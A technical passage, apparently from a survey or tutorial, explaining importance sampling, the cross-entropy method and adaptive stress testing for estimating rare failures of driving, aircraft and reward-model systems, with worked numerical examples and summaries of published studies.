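Uesato and colleagues also used the estimates to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid saved during training. Random sampling found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those. The version they chose using the guided estimates was more than three times as reliable as a random choice among the 36. Later versions were not always safer, so taking the last one would have been a poor choice.

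### Using weaker reward models to test a stronger one

The same approach could measure a reward model's errors. The developer saves earlier versions of the reward model or trains smaller ones, which make scoring errors more often. A network then learns f(x), now the probability that a run from starting condition x ends in a scoring error:

f(x) = P(dangerous | x) × P(accepted | dangerous, x)

Weaker policies can supply data for learning the first factor, and weaker reward models can supply data for the second. The second takes less work to learn because every version of the reward model can score the same labeled dangerous trajectories, whereas testing another policy requires new runs. The tester then draws starting conditions in proportion to b(x)√f(x), runs the current policy, and checks the final reward model's scores against the reference labels.

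Suppose that, in the braking example, an earlier reward model had training data only up to 4.2 and wrongly accepts everything from there upward. If the tester samples the base distribution restricted to that range, the final reward model mis-scores a quarter of the samples, and a relative error of 10% takes about 290 samples. Sampling from all dangerous outcomes instead would take about 830. Nearly all of the reduction from 29 million samples comes from knowing which outcomes are dangerous, and using the earlier reward model reduces the number by a further factor of three.

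The method fails if the final reward model makes mistakes that the earlier one did not. Suppose the final model also wrongly accepts outcomes between 4 and 4.1. The true joint error rate is then 14.4 per million, but the guided sample contains no outcomes below 4.2, so the estimate stays at 3.4 per million. Nothing in the sample would reveal the mistake. Keeping f above some minimum everywhere restores the support condition, but finding errors where f is low can still take a very large sample.

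How much different reward models' errors overlap is therefore crucial, and the evidence is mixed. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, Llama-Guard-3 shared half of Jev's confident misses, far more than chance would explain. But a sampler guided only by Llama-Guard-3's misses would rarely have sampled the other half.

A developer can test the assumption by fitting f to the earliest versions of the reward model and using it to predict the errors of a later version that still errs often enough for random sampling to measure. If the guided estimate doesn't match the random-sampling estimate, the developer has no reason to trust it for the final version. A match is some evidence that the guided estimate will be accurate for the final version, but that version could still have learned a new mistake.

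Sometimes the developer already has a large collection of trajectories and pays only for reference labels. The developer can then score the whole collection with the final reward model before labeling any of it. Only accepted trajectories can have been mis-scored, so the developer can label only those, sampling them according to how likely each one is to be dangerous.

Experiments with ordinary classifiers show how well a model can guide such labeling. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) used language models to choose which test items to label when measuring another language model's average loss. Models with 7 billion parameters could choose items for testing models ten times as large. Guided selection typically reduced the estimation error by 25–50% compared with random selection. This improvement is modest compared with that of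 Uesato and colleagues, but estimating average loss doesn't require finding rare events, so random selection was already reasonably efficient.

Two failures in these experiments would also matter for reward models. On a set of movie reviews, the larger guide did poorly because many reference labels were wrong. Of the 45 items where the tested model had the highest loss, 75% were mislabeled, and the estimate improved once the researchers removed the suspicious items. On harder exam questions, weak guides became less useful, but a small model from a different family worked well. A developer may therefore do better using an unrelated reward model as a guide than an earlier version of the one being tested.

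Choosing examples to label by the reward model's own uncertainty is riskier. Sawade and colleagues chose test emails for a spam filter by how unsure the filter was, and 70 labels chosen this way gave about the same accuracy as 200 chosen at random. With a simpler classifier that was often wrong with extreme confidence, this method did worse than random selection because it rarely chose the confident mistakes. Jev's confident misses are the same kind of error.

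### Choosing disturbances step by step

In a long episode, the starting condition may not help much in predicting how it will end. A crash may require several unlikely moves by other drivers, each at the right moment. A proposal that fixes the whole sequence in advance must specify more with every added step, and it cannot respond to what the car does.

*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* uses a state-dependent proposal, which chooses each disturbance after seeing the current state of the simulation. Let b(a | s) be the probability of disturbance a in state s under the base distribution, and q(a | s) its probability under the proposal. The simulator computes the next state by the same rules in both cases, so the probabilities of those transitions cancel. The weight of an episode is a product over its steps:

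w(τ) = Π b(aₜ | sₜ₋₁) / q(aₜ | sₜ₋₁)

The tester needs to know only how likely each disturbance is, and can treat the rest of the simulator as a black box.

The ideal proposal also has a step-by-step form. Let V(s) be the probability that an episode now in state s will end in the rare event, and let V(s, a) be that probability after disturbance a. Then:

q*(a | s) = b(a | s) × V(s, a) / V(s)

If the chance of a crash is one in 1,000 and another car's sudden lane change would raise it to one in 100, the ideal proposal makes that lane change ten times as likely as usual. In a test of a reward model, V would be the probability that the episode ends in a scoring error.

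This formula assumes that the event is decided at the end of the episode and that each disturbance fully determines the next state, so V(s, a) is V of the next state. Each step multiplies the weight by V of the current state divided by V of the next state. The intermediate values cancel, leaving V at the start divided by V at the end. V at the end is 1 when the event has occurred, so every such episode has weight p, as under the ideal proposal for whole trajectories.

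The tester knows neither V nor p, so has to approximate the ideal. The 2022 study tried two algorithms, one that learns the proposal directly from failed episodes and one that first learns V. It tested them on a simulated pendulum that a controller tries to keep upright for 20 steps despite random pushes. The controller fails about twice in 100,000 episodes, so random sampling would produce about one failure in the test's 50,000 episodes.

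Over ten repetitions, random sampling had an average error of about 100% of the true rate. When the pushes came in a few fixed sizes, a proposal that ignored the pendulum's state had an error of 51–62%. Directly learning a state-dependent proposal reduced the error to 11–22%, and learning V first reduced it to 35–43%.

When the pushes could be any size, a single directly learned proposal tended to find falls in only one direction and underestimated the rate by about half. Using two proposals, each specialized in one direction, reduced the average error to 10%.

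Both algorithms failed in early experiments with high-dimensional disturbances, where several quantities change at every step. The researchers suggest replacing the simple normal distributions they used at each step with more flexible ones. For language models, where each step adds one token to the response, an altered copy of the model can serve as the proposal distribution.

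## The cross-entropy method

In the braking example, a tester can choose a good proposal by hand because there is only one variable, but a drive among several other cars has far too many. With the cross-entropy method, the tester samples trajectories, shifts the proposal toward the ones that came closest to the rare event, and repeats. Reuven Rubinstein, an operations researcher, developed the method in the late 1990s to estimate rare-event probabilities in random networks. Corso and colleagues list later uses in testing aircraft collision-avoidance systems and automated vehicles.

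### Choosing the closest proposal

The tester first picks a family of distributions that differ only in some adjustable parameters θ. An example is the family of normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, where θ is the mean. The goal is to find the member qθ that is closest to the ideal proposal q*, which produces only scoring errors, in their natural proportions. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

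D(q*, qθ) = Σ q*(τ) × ln(q*(τ) / qθ(τ))

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same. It grows when qθ gives little probability to errors that are common under q*, and it is infinite when qθ cannot produce some of them.

The tester cannot calculate q*, because it contains the unknown error rate p. But substituting q*(τ) = b(τ)I(τ)/p shows that θ affects only one term of the divergence, and that p merely multiplies this term by a constant. The best θ is therefore the one that maximizes:

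Σ b(τ) I(τ) ln qθ(τ)

With N samples from any current proposal, the tester can estimate this sum as:

(1/N) × Σ w(τᵢ) I(τᵢ) ln qθ(τᵢ)

Maximizing this expression is ordinary maximum-likelihood fitting, except that it uses only the scoring errors and counts each one by its importance weight. For many common families the solution is a simple average. With normal distributions of fixed width, the new mean is the weighted average of x over the errors:

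new mean = Σ w(xᵢ) I(xᵢ) xᵢ / Σ w(xᵢ) I(xᵢ)

A tester could instead look for the θ that gives the estimate the lowest variance, but De Boer, Kroese and colleagues (2005) explain in *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* that this usually requires complicated numerical optimization. In the braking example, the simpler cross-entropy criterion gives a mean of 4.70, while the variance is lowest at a mean of about 4.61. Both proposals need about 510 samples for a relative error of 10%.

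### The algorithm step by step

The fit needs scoring errors to work with. In the braking example, 1,000 samples from the base distribution have only a 0.3% chance of containing one, and without any errors the sum is zero for every θ. The tester therefore starts with an easier event and makes it harder in stages. This requires a graded score S(τ), which measures how close a trajectory came to the rare event. If the event occurs when S(τ) reaches s*, the steps are:

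1. Use the base distribution as the first proposal. Choose a sample size N and a worst fraction, typically between 1% and 10%.
2. Draw N trajectories from the current proposal and calculate their graded scores.
3. Set a temporary threshold that only the worst fraction of the trajectories reach. If it lies beyond s*, use s* instead.
4. Calculate the importance weight of each trajectory that reaches the threshold.
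5. Refit θ to these weighted trajectories to get the next proposal.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the threshold has reached s* and the refit is done.
7. Draw fresh trajectories from the final proposal and calculate the importance sampling estimate.

In the braking example, x can serve as the graded score, with s* = 4.5. The table shows the rounds for a worst fraction of 10% and a sample so large that chance doesn't affect the results.

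| Round | Proposal mean | Threshold | Mean after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 4.5 | 4.70 |

In the third round, the worst 10% begins at 4.60, so the tester uses 4.5. About 12% of the samples are now scoring errors. With 1,000 samples in each round, the fitting takes 3,000 samples and the final estimate takes about 510, compared with 29 million for random sampling.

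The weights in step 4 keep the fit tied to the base distribution. Without them, each round would push the proposal further toward extreme values. De Boer and colleagues drop the weights when they want to find the single highest-scoring case and don't need its probability. A tester who reuses code written for that purpose will get a search for failures rather than a well-fitted proposal.

In the tutorial's example, De Boer and colleagues estimate the probability that the shortest path through a network with five links of random length is at least 2 units long. They used five rounds of 1,000 samples to fit the proposal and a final 100,000 to estimate the probability, which came to 1.34 × 10⁻⁵ with a relative error of 3%. Random sampling needed 100 million samples for the same precision. The fitted proposal made one link almost seven times as long on average but barely changed the average length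 of another. Owen made the same kind of choice by hand when he lengthened only the tasks on a project's critical path.

The standard method discards most of each round's samples. *Cross-entropy-based importance sampling with failure-informed dimension reduction for rare event simulation* (2020) describes an improved version that replaces the sharp threshold with a smooth curve, so that all N samples contribute to the refit.

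### Choosing the family

The method can only find the best distribution in the family that the tester chose. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) studied an automated car when another car cuts in front of it, using a single simple distribution for each variable. Huang, Zhao and colleagues tested how much the choice of family matters in the same situation in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017). They divided each variable's range into pieces and fitted a separate distribution to each piece, so the proposal could change the tail without changing the rest.

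Their data came from 403,581 lane changes recorded on real roads. The simulated car crashed in about 7.4 of every 10 million lane changes. The researchers counted how many simulations they needed to estimate this rate to within 20% with 80% confidence.

| Simulations | Random sampling | Single distribution | Piecewise distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| To fit the proposal | none | 30,000 | 24,000 |
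| For the final estimate | 55 million | 12,320 | 7,840 |
| Total | 55 million | 42,320 | 31,840 |

The piecewise family reduced the final sample by 36% and the total by 25%. Huang and colleagues report a 7,000-fold speedup over random sampling, but this excludes the simulations used for fitting. With those included, the speedup is about 1,700-fold.

A more flexible family has more parameters to fit, and the fit can fail in more ways. If a round contains no crashes from one piece, the refit sets that piece's probability to zero. Later rounds then never sample from it, and the final estimate leaves out any crashes there. Huang and colleagues prevent this by giving every piece a minimum probability, such as 1%. De Boer and colleagues instead average the new parameters with the old ones. *Bayesian improved cross entropy method for network reliability assessment* (2022) replaces the weighted fit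 with a Bayesian one for networks with discrete variables.

A proposal family can also model how people drive. In *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019) used three parameters for how much the other driver cares about distance, time to collision and progress. They compared this family with a standard cross-entropy proposal on near-crashes during lane changes. By the averages they report, their proposal produced near-crashes in 3.4% of runs, compared with 4.1% for the standard one, although they write that theirs produced them more often. The variance of its importance weights was 99% lower. The share of failures in the sample is a poor measure of a proposal, because a few very large weights can make an estimate unreliable even when failures are common.

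### A highway test with about 500 dimensions

O'Kelly and colleagues applied the method to a much larger problem. Their simulator reproduces about 2 km of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California, where the car under test drives among five others. They tested two driving policies. One relied mainly on lidar, which measures distances with lasers, and the other steered from rendered camera images.

To model the other drivers, the researchers trained neural networks on US Department of Transportation recordings of highway traffic. They used generative adversarial imitation learning, in which one network controls a car and a second learns to distinguish its driving from the recorded driving. Training rewards the first network for driving that the second classifies as human. The researchers trained several such drivers, fitted a normal distribution to their network weights, and sampled from it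 to give each simulated run a slightly different driving style. The resulting model may still be inaccurate for rare behavior.

Each run draws 404 network weights along with the cars' starting positions, headings and speeds, for about 500 dimensions in all. The graded score is the lowest time-to-collision during the run. This is the time until the tested car would hit another if both kept their current speed and heading:

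time-to-collision = distance / speed at which the distance is shrinking

The researchers restricted the proposals the method could choose. It could change the shape of the starting-condition distributions only within set limits and move the mean of each network weight by at most 0.01, and it could not change the covariance of the network weights. These restrictions kept the importance weights numerically stable and the other drivers' behavior reasonably human, but they also prevented the proposal from getting very close to the ideal one.

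With the lidar policy, the researchers ran 100 rounds of 5,000 simulations to fit a proposal for times-to-collision of at most 0.14 seconds. A worst fraction of 1% worked best of those they tried. Each update gave the new fit a weight of 80% and the old proposal 20%. They kept the proposal from the most dangerous round, which consistently worked better than keeping the last one.

The fitted proposals boxed in the tested car and made the cars behind it 20% faster. They also made the other drivers change lanes and brake hard more often. The table gives the estimated rates per million runs, with standard errors.

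| Time-to-collision at most | Random sampling, 1.3 million runs | Cross-entropy, 100,000 runs | Random sampling, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 s | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 | 20 ± 14 |
| 0.15 s | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 66 ± 15 | 100 ± 32 |
| 0.19 s | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,080 ± 95 | 1,320 ± 115 |
| 0.20 s | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,640 ± 140 | 1,850 ± 136 |

For the two rarest events, the cross-entropy estimates agree with the 1.3-million-run baseline and have smaller standard errors than random sampling with 100,000 runs. At 0.19 seconds, the cross-entropy estimate is 19% below the baseline, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors. Random sampling did better there, but the researchers had fitted the proposal distribution for 0.14 seconds, where events are about 100 times rarer.

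### Counting the simulations used for fitting

O'Kelly and colleagues report that their method speeds up testing by a factor of 2 to 20 over random sampling. That factor is how many more dangerous events the method produces per run after the proposal has been fitted, so it excludes the 500,000 simulations they ran to fit the lidar proposal.

With those included, each cross-entropy estimate in the table took 600,000 simulations. In this setup, the same number of random runs would have given more precise estimates. At the baseline rates, their standard errors would have been about 4.5, 12, 47 and 56 per million, compared with 8.9, 15, 95 and 140 for the cross-entropy method.

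The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the researchers were using the lidar policy to find good settings and may have run more rounds than they needed. The number of fitting runs is also fixed, so it matters less in a longer test. With a 16-fold reduction in variance, the best result they report, a test needs about 33,000 final runs to save as many runs as 500,000 fitting runs use. With a twofold reduction, it needs 500,000 final runs.

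The camera policy is a fairer test. Its simulations were about 15 times slower, so the researchers reused the settings from the lidar policy and fitted the proposal with only 20 rounds of 1,000. They then estimated these rates per million runs:

| Time-to-collision at most | Cross-entropy, 50,000 runs | Random sampling, 50,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 s | 59 ± 18 | 113 ± 46 |
| 0.23 s | 130 ± 29 | 206 ± 62 |
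| 0.24 s | 190 ± 31 | 432 ± 90 |
| 0.25 s | 452 ± 135 | 675 ± 113 |

Even if random sampling had also been given the 20,000 fitting runs, the cross-entropy estimates would have had between a third and a sixth of its variance at the three lowest thresholds, but about twice its variance at 0.25 seconds. All four cross-entropy estimates are also 33–56% lower than the random ones, and the researchers had no larger baseline for this policy to check them against. The smaller standard errors may therefore mean that the proposal worked well, or that it missed some kinds of dangerous run.

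A tester can reduce the computation needed for fitting by using rough approximations in the early rounds, when the proposal is still far from its target. *Selecting Reduced Models in the Cross-Entropy Method* (2018) does this for a pollution alert problem, choosing from a set of simplified models in each round according to the accuracy needed.

### Why more dimensions make fitting harder

Each refit estimates many parameters from few trajectories. In the lidar test, the method had to set the means of 404 network weights from only 50 runs, the worst 1% of a round. Small errors in many parameters add up because a trajectory's importance weight is a product over all the dimensions.

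*The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation* (Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn, 2013) shows this with 80 biased coins. Each lands heads 10% of the time, and the rare event is getting at least 48 heads. Since the coins are identical, the best proposal gives every coin the same 60% chance of heads. After five rounds of 10,000 samples, the fitted chances varied widely from coin to coin. The final estimate was 3 × 10⁻²⁸ with an estimated relative error of 30%, but the true probability is 8.1 × 10⁻²⁸.

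The researchers then fitted the proposal to samples drawn approximately from the ideal distribution, using a Markov chain that changes one coin at a time and never leaves the rare event. They used a fifth as many fitting samples and got an estimate of 7.96 × 10⁻²⁸, with a relative error of 1%. This method requires an explicit formula for the graded score, which a driving simulator doesn't have.

Other methods reduce the number of parameters. *Cross-entropy-based importance sampling with failure-informed dimension reduction for rare event simulation* looks for the few directions that matter most for failure, and *Improvement of the cross-entropy method in high dimension for failure probability estimation* (2020) projects onto a single direction. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020) follows the gradient of the graded score toward failure and reports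 better results than competing methods on rockets and automated driving. It requires that gradient, which is hard to get from a black-box simulator. For long episodes, *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* extends the cross-entropy method to proposals that depend on the current state.

### A graded score for scoring errors

For a crash, time-to-collision is a natural graded score. A scoring error has two parts, danger and acceptance, and the graded score has to measure how close a trajectory came to both. Let d(τ) measure danger, with zero as the point where the reference label changes to "dangerous". The reward model's margin is R(τ) − c, which is zero or more when it accepts the trajectory. One simple choice is the smaller of the two:

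S(τ) = min(d(τ), R(τ) − c)

This score reaches zero exactly when the trajectory is a scoring error. Adding the two quantities would not work, because a perfectly safe trajectory with a very high reward could score as well as a real error. The two quantities also need comparable scales, so the tester can divide each by its standard deviation in the first round. Huang and colleagues used a similar approach for crashes, with separate thresholds for distance and time-to-collision that they tightened over the rounds. They counted a run if it met either threshold, whereas a scoring error has to meet both.

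In the braking example, let d(x) = x − 4. The reward model accepts everything below 4, so the combined score rises with x at first and the method works almost as before. But the method can get stuck if the reward model correctly rejects moderately dangerous outcomes. Suppose it clearly rejects all outcomes from 4 up to 5.5 and wrongly accepts those from 5.5 upward. Safe near misses just below 4 then have the highest scores outside the error region. With a worst fraction of 10%, the proposal settles at a mean of about 3.95. About 6% of its samples are scoring errors, but the threshold never reaches zero because 10% of the samples would have to be errors. A worst fraction of 5% solves the problem here, but not if the rejected range is much wider.

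The tester can avoid this problem by fitting the proposal to all dangerous trajectories, whether or not the reward model mis-scores them. In the original braking example, this moves the mean to 4.23, where 39% of the samples are scoring errors, and a relative error of 10% takes about 550 samples instead of 510. The fitted proposal does not depend on the reward model, so the tester can run the simulations once and score the same trajectories with each new version of the model. This approach works less well if the scoring errors occupy a small part of the dangerous region. Once the sample contains enough scoring errors, the tester can refit the proposal to those alone.

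The graded score doesn't have to match the event exactly, because the tester uses it only to fit the proposal. The final estimate can still count scoring errors by the yes-or-no definition. A poor graded score then makes the estimate less precise but leaves it unbiased, as long as the proposal can still produce every error.

O'Kelly and colleagues used time-to-collision for both fitting and counting, so their rates are not crash rates. They measured it from the center of the tested car, which is closer to the sides than to the ends, so the lowest values often came from sideswipes. In their example videos, a crash and a run without one both had a time-to-collision of 0.23 seconds. A tester estimating how often a reward model errs would do better to fit with time-to-collision and count with a collision test.

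### When the only signal is yes or no

Uesato and colleagues argue that the cross-entropy method would not work well for their agents, because each episode gives only a yes-or-no result. If almost every episode scores the same "no failure", the method has no worst 10% to move toward. They estimated that fitting a good proposal for their humanoid would take far more episodes than they had used to train it, so they learned from weaker agents instead.

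The objection is correct when the signal is strictly yes or no, but such signals are often derived from a graded quantity. Uesato and colleagues counted a fall when the humanoid's head dropped below a fixed height, so the lowest head height in an episode could serve as a graded score, though they did not test this. It might not help much, since the humanoid could stay at full height in nearly every episode and topple without warning in the rest.

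Another approach is to learn a graded signal from the yes-or-no results. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* fits a surrogate, a model that takes little compute and predicts the probability of failure at each point, and uses it to choose where to test next. *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (2022) also works with results such as "success" or "failure". It chooses each test to classify as much of the remaining unclassified probability as possible. These methods must find a failure before they can learn where the boundary of the failure region lies, and a surrogate is harder to fit when there are many variables.

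A reward model usually supplies half of the graded score because it returns a number, but the reference label is harder to get in graded form. A simulator can measure how close two cars came, and a judge model can return a probability of harm instead of a verdict. If the label comes from people who only mark trajectories as safe or dangerous, the reward model's margin is of little use until the tester finds some dangerous trajectories. In that case, the tester has to ask for severity ratings, fit a surrogate, or start from weaker policies that produce danger more often.

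## Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the single most probable trajectory that ends in failure, whereas the cross-entropy method fits a distribution to many near failures. At each step of a simulation, a learning algorithm picks a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or another driver's lane change. The algorithm receives a reward for making the system fail, and a higher one if the disturbances are likely to occur naturally.

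Researchers from NASA, Stanford University and other institutions developed the method to test collision-avoidance software for aircraft. Others have used it on automated cars and, in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), on ships. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) reports that adaptive stress testing found more failures in flight software than random sampling or the cross-entropy method did.

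Likelihood matters because some failures are nearly always possible. Almost any car will crash if an oncoming driver swerves into its lane at the last moment. A search weighted toward likely disturbances is more likely to find a failure worth fixing.

### The search as a decision problem

The method treats the search as a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step decisions in which the next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. Here the actions are the disturbances, and the system under test is part of the environment. Let b(aₜ | sₜ₋₁) be the probability of disturbance aₜ under the base distribution, given the previous state. The goal is to:

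maximize Π b(aₜ | sₜ₋₁), provided that the trajectory ends in failure

Reinforcement learning maximizes a sum of rewards, so *Adaptive Stress Testing* turns the product into a sum of logarithms and replaces the condition with a reward at the end:

- each step before the end: log b(aₜ | sₜ₋₁)
- end of a trajectory that fails: a bonus B
- end of a trajectory that does not fail: −m, where m is the miss distance

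The miss distance measures how close the trajectory came to failure, so the algorithm has something to improve before it finds a failure. Without such a measure, the tester can use a large fixed penalty, but the search usually takes longer. All failures earn the same bonus, so once the algorithm has found one, it can raise its reward only by finding a more likely failure.

Maximizing the reward solves the original problem only if the bonus is large enough for the most likely failure to outscore every safe trajectory. In the braking example, scoring errors begin at x = 4.5, and the log-likelihood of x is −x²/2 plus a constant. Suppose the miss distance is 4.5 − x. With no bonus, the search would return x = 1, an ordinary, safe outcome that scores −4.0, while x = 4.5 scores −10.1. With any bonus above about 6.1, it returns x = 4.5.

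Testers rarely know in advance how large the bonus for finding a failure must be, so they choose a very large one. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) gets the same effect by giving failures a reward of zero and penalizing every other outcome very heavily.

### Tree search when the simulator hides its state

Many simulators don't reveal their internal state. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied its collision-avoidance software as a compiled program that keeps memory between steps. A search algorithm cannot read that memory or reset it to an earlier point.

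The solution was to have the algorithm choose random seeds instead of disturbances. A seed sets the simulator's random number generator, so the same seeds in the same order always produce the same trajectory. At each step, the simulator uses the seed to draw a disturbance from the base distribution. It then returns the disturbance's likelihood, the miss distance and whether a failure has occurred. To return to an earlier state, the algorithm restarts the simulation and replays the seeds that led there.

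The algorithm is a version of Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the seed sequences it has tried:

1. Start a new simulation at the root of the tree.
2. At a point visited N times before, try a new random seed if the number of seeds tried there is below kN^α. Otherwise, reuse the seed with the highest value of Q + u√(ln N / n). Q is the average total reward that followed this seed, n is the number of times the algorithm has used it, and u controls how much it explores.
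3. On reaching a sequence that is not yet in the tree, add it and finish the simulation with random seeds.
4. Update Q for each seed along the path, and start again from step 1.
5. When the budget runs out, return the trajectory with the highest total reward.

With the aircraft study's settings of k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, the algorithm tries about 320 seeds for the first step over 2,000 simulations. It uses the remaining simulations to extend the more promising seeds.

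Tree search helps most when a failure builds up gradually. Suppose a crash needs four moves in a row that each occur one time in 100. Random sampling would take about 100 million simulations to produce it, but an algorithm that counted each move as progress could find all four in several hundred tries. For a failure that depends on a single extreme disturbance, searching over seeds is no faster than random sampling, because every new seed is an ordinary draw from the base distribution. In the braking example, both would take about 294,000 draws on average to reach 4.5. An algorithm that chooses x directly avoids this problem.

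### Near collisions between aircraft

*Adaptive Stress Testing* describes tests of prototypes of ACAS X, which aviation authorities have since accepted as the successor to TCAS, the current collision-avoidance system. Both systems warn pilots of a conflict and tell them to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The miss distance was the distance between the aircraft at their closest point.

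The disturbances were the maneuvers that pilots made when they had no instruction to follow. For encounters between two aircraft, these maneuvers and the starting positions came from a statistical model of US air traffic based on radar data. The simulated pilots obeyed every instruction, waiting five seconds before responding to the first and three seconds before responding to later ones.

The researchers searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, running 2,000 simulations of up to 50 seconds for each, and found near collisions in 18 of them. They also searched 100 encounters between three aircraft, with 1,000 simulations each, and found near collisions in 25. When a search finds nothing, the encounter may be safe or the algorithm may have missed a failure, and the result doesn't show which.

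Several of the near collisions happened because the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting. An instruction to climb then sent the lower aircraft back toward the other. In other cases, a pilot maneuvered sharply against the instruction before obeying it, which the researchers considered very unlikely in practice. With three aircraft, the search found a flaw in the coordination messages, which pass between two aircraft at a time. All three could receive conflicting messages and get the same instruction, so none gained vertical separation. The development team already knew of this problem and was working on it.

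The researchers also compared tree search with random sampling, giving each the same computing time on a laptop. Tree search found more near collisions as the time increased, while random sampling found none at any of the time limits they tried.

The researchers got the 18% by starting the aircraft on courses likely to bring them close and letting the algorithm choose the worst maneuvers it could find, so it is not a collision rate. The rates for ACAS X came from ordinary simulation. In about six million encounters from the same traffic model, a later prototype had 1.7 near collisions per 10,000, compared with 2.2 for TCAS.

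### Crashes at a pedestrian crossing

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour. The algorithm controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the noise in the car's sensors. The paper compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to choose the disturbances directly.

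| Starting setup | Simulator steps, tree search | Simulator steps, deep learning | Reward, tree search | Reward, deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m from the middle of the lane | 4.9 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m from the middle of the lane | 18,500 | 0.8 million | −38 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 16 million | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

Deep learning found crashes with better rewards than tree search did in all three setups. The researchers also report that it took less than 1% as many simulator steps, but they had multiplied the average length of a tree search run by 100 to allow for repeated runs. Based on the table's averages for a single run, deep learning took between 1/16 and 1/6 as many steps as tree search in two setups and 43 times as many in the easiest one.

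Tree search did worse on reward partly because it chose seeds, each of which set the movement of both pedestrians and all the sensor noise. It could not keep a useful movement and remove the unnecessary noise that came with it.

The rewards in this study only approximate likelihood. For a disturbance M standard deviations from its average, the penalty was log(1 + M), but the log-likelihood of a normal distribution falls by M²/2. Four disturbances of one standard deviation each are therefore about 400 times as likely as a single disturbance of four standard deviations, yet the single disturbance gets a smaller penalty, so the crash with the highest reward may not be the most likely one.

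A more practical problem was that many of the crashes were the pedestrian's fault. In two of the setups, the pedestrian turned toward the car and walked into it, which gave the car's designers nothing to fix. The remaining setup exposed a real flaw in the car, which ignored pedestrians until they had stepped into the road.

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, changed the reward to find crashes in which the car was at fault. They used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules, to determine whether the car responded properly at each moment. A crash counted as a failure only if the car had broken the rules for more than a chosen share of the time. The car was blameless in most of the crashes found with the original reward. It broke the rules in every crash found with the new reward, and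 in most of them it did so for more than a quarter of the simulation. In one, sensor noise caused the car to drive straight at a pedestrian without stopping.

The researchers also dealt with repetition by adding a reward for failures whose paths differed from those already found. They tested this with two cars and two pedestrians, and counted any approach within half a meter as a failure. With the original reward, all 25 failures involved a pedestrian walking up to a car that had already stopped. With the new reward, 15 were of this kind, four involved a car getting too close to a pedestrian, and six involved the cars getting too close to each other.

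Each search in these studies covered only one starting position. In *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) trained one network on a continuous range of starting positions and speeds, which they divided into 32 regions for testing. The network found crashes in all 32 regions when it tried many starting points in each. Tree search, run only from the center of each region, found crashes in 21. From the centers alone, the network found crashes in 25, and separate networks trained for each center found them in 30. The most likely crash did not start from any of the centers, so searching only from them would have missed it.

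### Searching for failures of one system but not another

A tester may want cases in which a new system fails and an older one does not. *Adaptive Stress Testing* extends the method to find such cases and calls the extension differential adaptive stress testing. Two copies of the simulator run in parallel with the same seeds, one containing the new system and the other the older one. At the end, the algorithm receives the usual reward for the new system minus the usual reward for the older one. At each step, it also receives the log-likelihoods of the disturbances in both simulations, which can differ once the simulations diverge.

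The researchers used this method to look for near collisions that occurred with ACAS X but not with TCAS. They searched 2,700 encounters with 3,000 simulations each and kept the ten best paths from each encounter. Of these 27,000 paths, 28 contained near collisions, and those 28 came from ten encounters. Some of the near collisions occurred because ACAS X waits longer than TCAS before giving instructions, which reduces unnecessary alerts but leaves less time to respond when aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

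The reverse search, for near collisions that occurred with TCAS but not with ACAS X, found 39 from 22 encounters. The researchers found it reassuring that this result agreed with ordinary simulations, in which ACAS X was also safer. The number of encounters is the better basis for comparison because several paths from one encounter may show almost the same failure, but neither number measures how often the systems fail.

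This reward keeps rising as the aircraft in the baseline simulation get farther apart, even when the distance is already safe. The algorithm may therefore choose less likely disturbances to increase that distance, so it does not always find the most likely difference.

### A version for reward models

A tester can use the same idea to compare a reward model with the reference label, treating a scoring error as the failure event. This requires only one simulation, because both are applied to the same finished trajectory and neither affects it. This assumes that the policy doesn't use the reward model while it runs.

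The miss distance has to reflect both danger and acceptance. With the danger measure d(τ) and the margin R(τ) − c from the previous section, a suitable miss distance is:

m(τ) = max(−d(τ), c − R(τ))

This is the graded score from the cross-entropy method with its sign reversed. The rest of the reward is unchanged: a bonus B for a scoring error, −m(τ) for any other ending, and the log-likelihood of each disturbance.

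The crosswalk studies show why the tester must also define "dangerous." Suppose a car stops correctly and a pedestrian runs into it. If the reward model is supposed to judge the car's driving, a good score may be right, but it would count as an error if every collision were labeled dangerous. The search would probably return many such cases because they are easy to produce. When the reward model is judging driving, the reference label should therefore count only collisions the car could have avoided.

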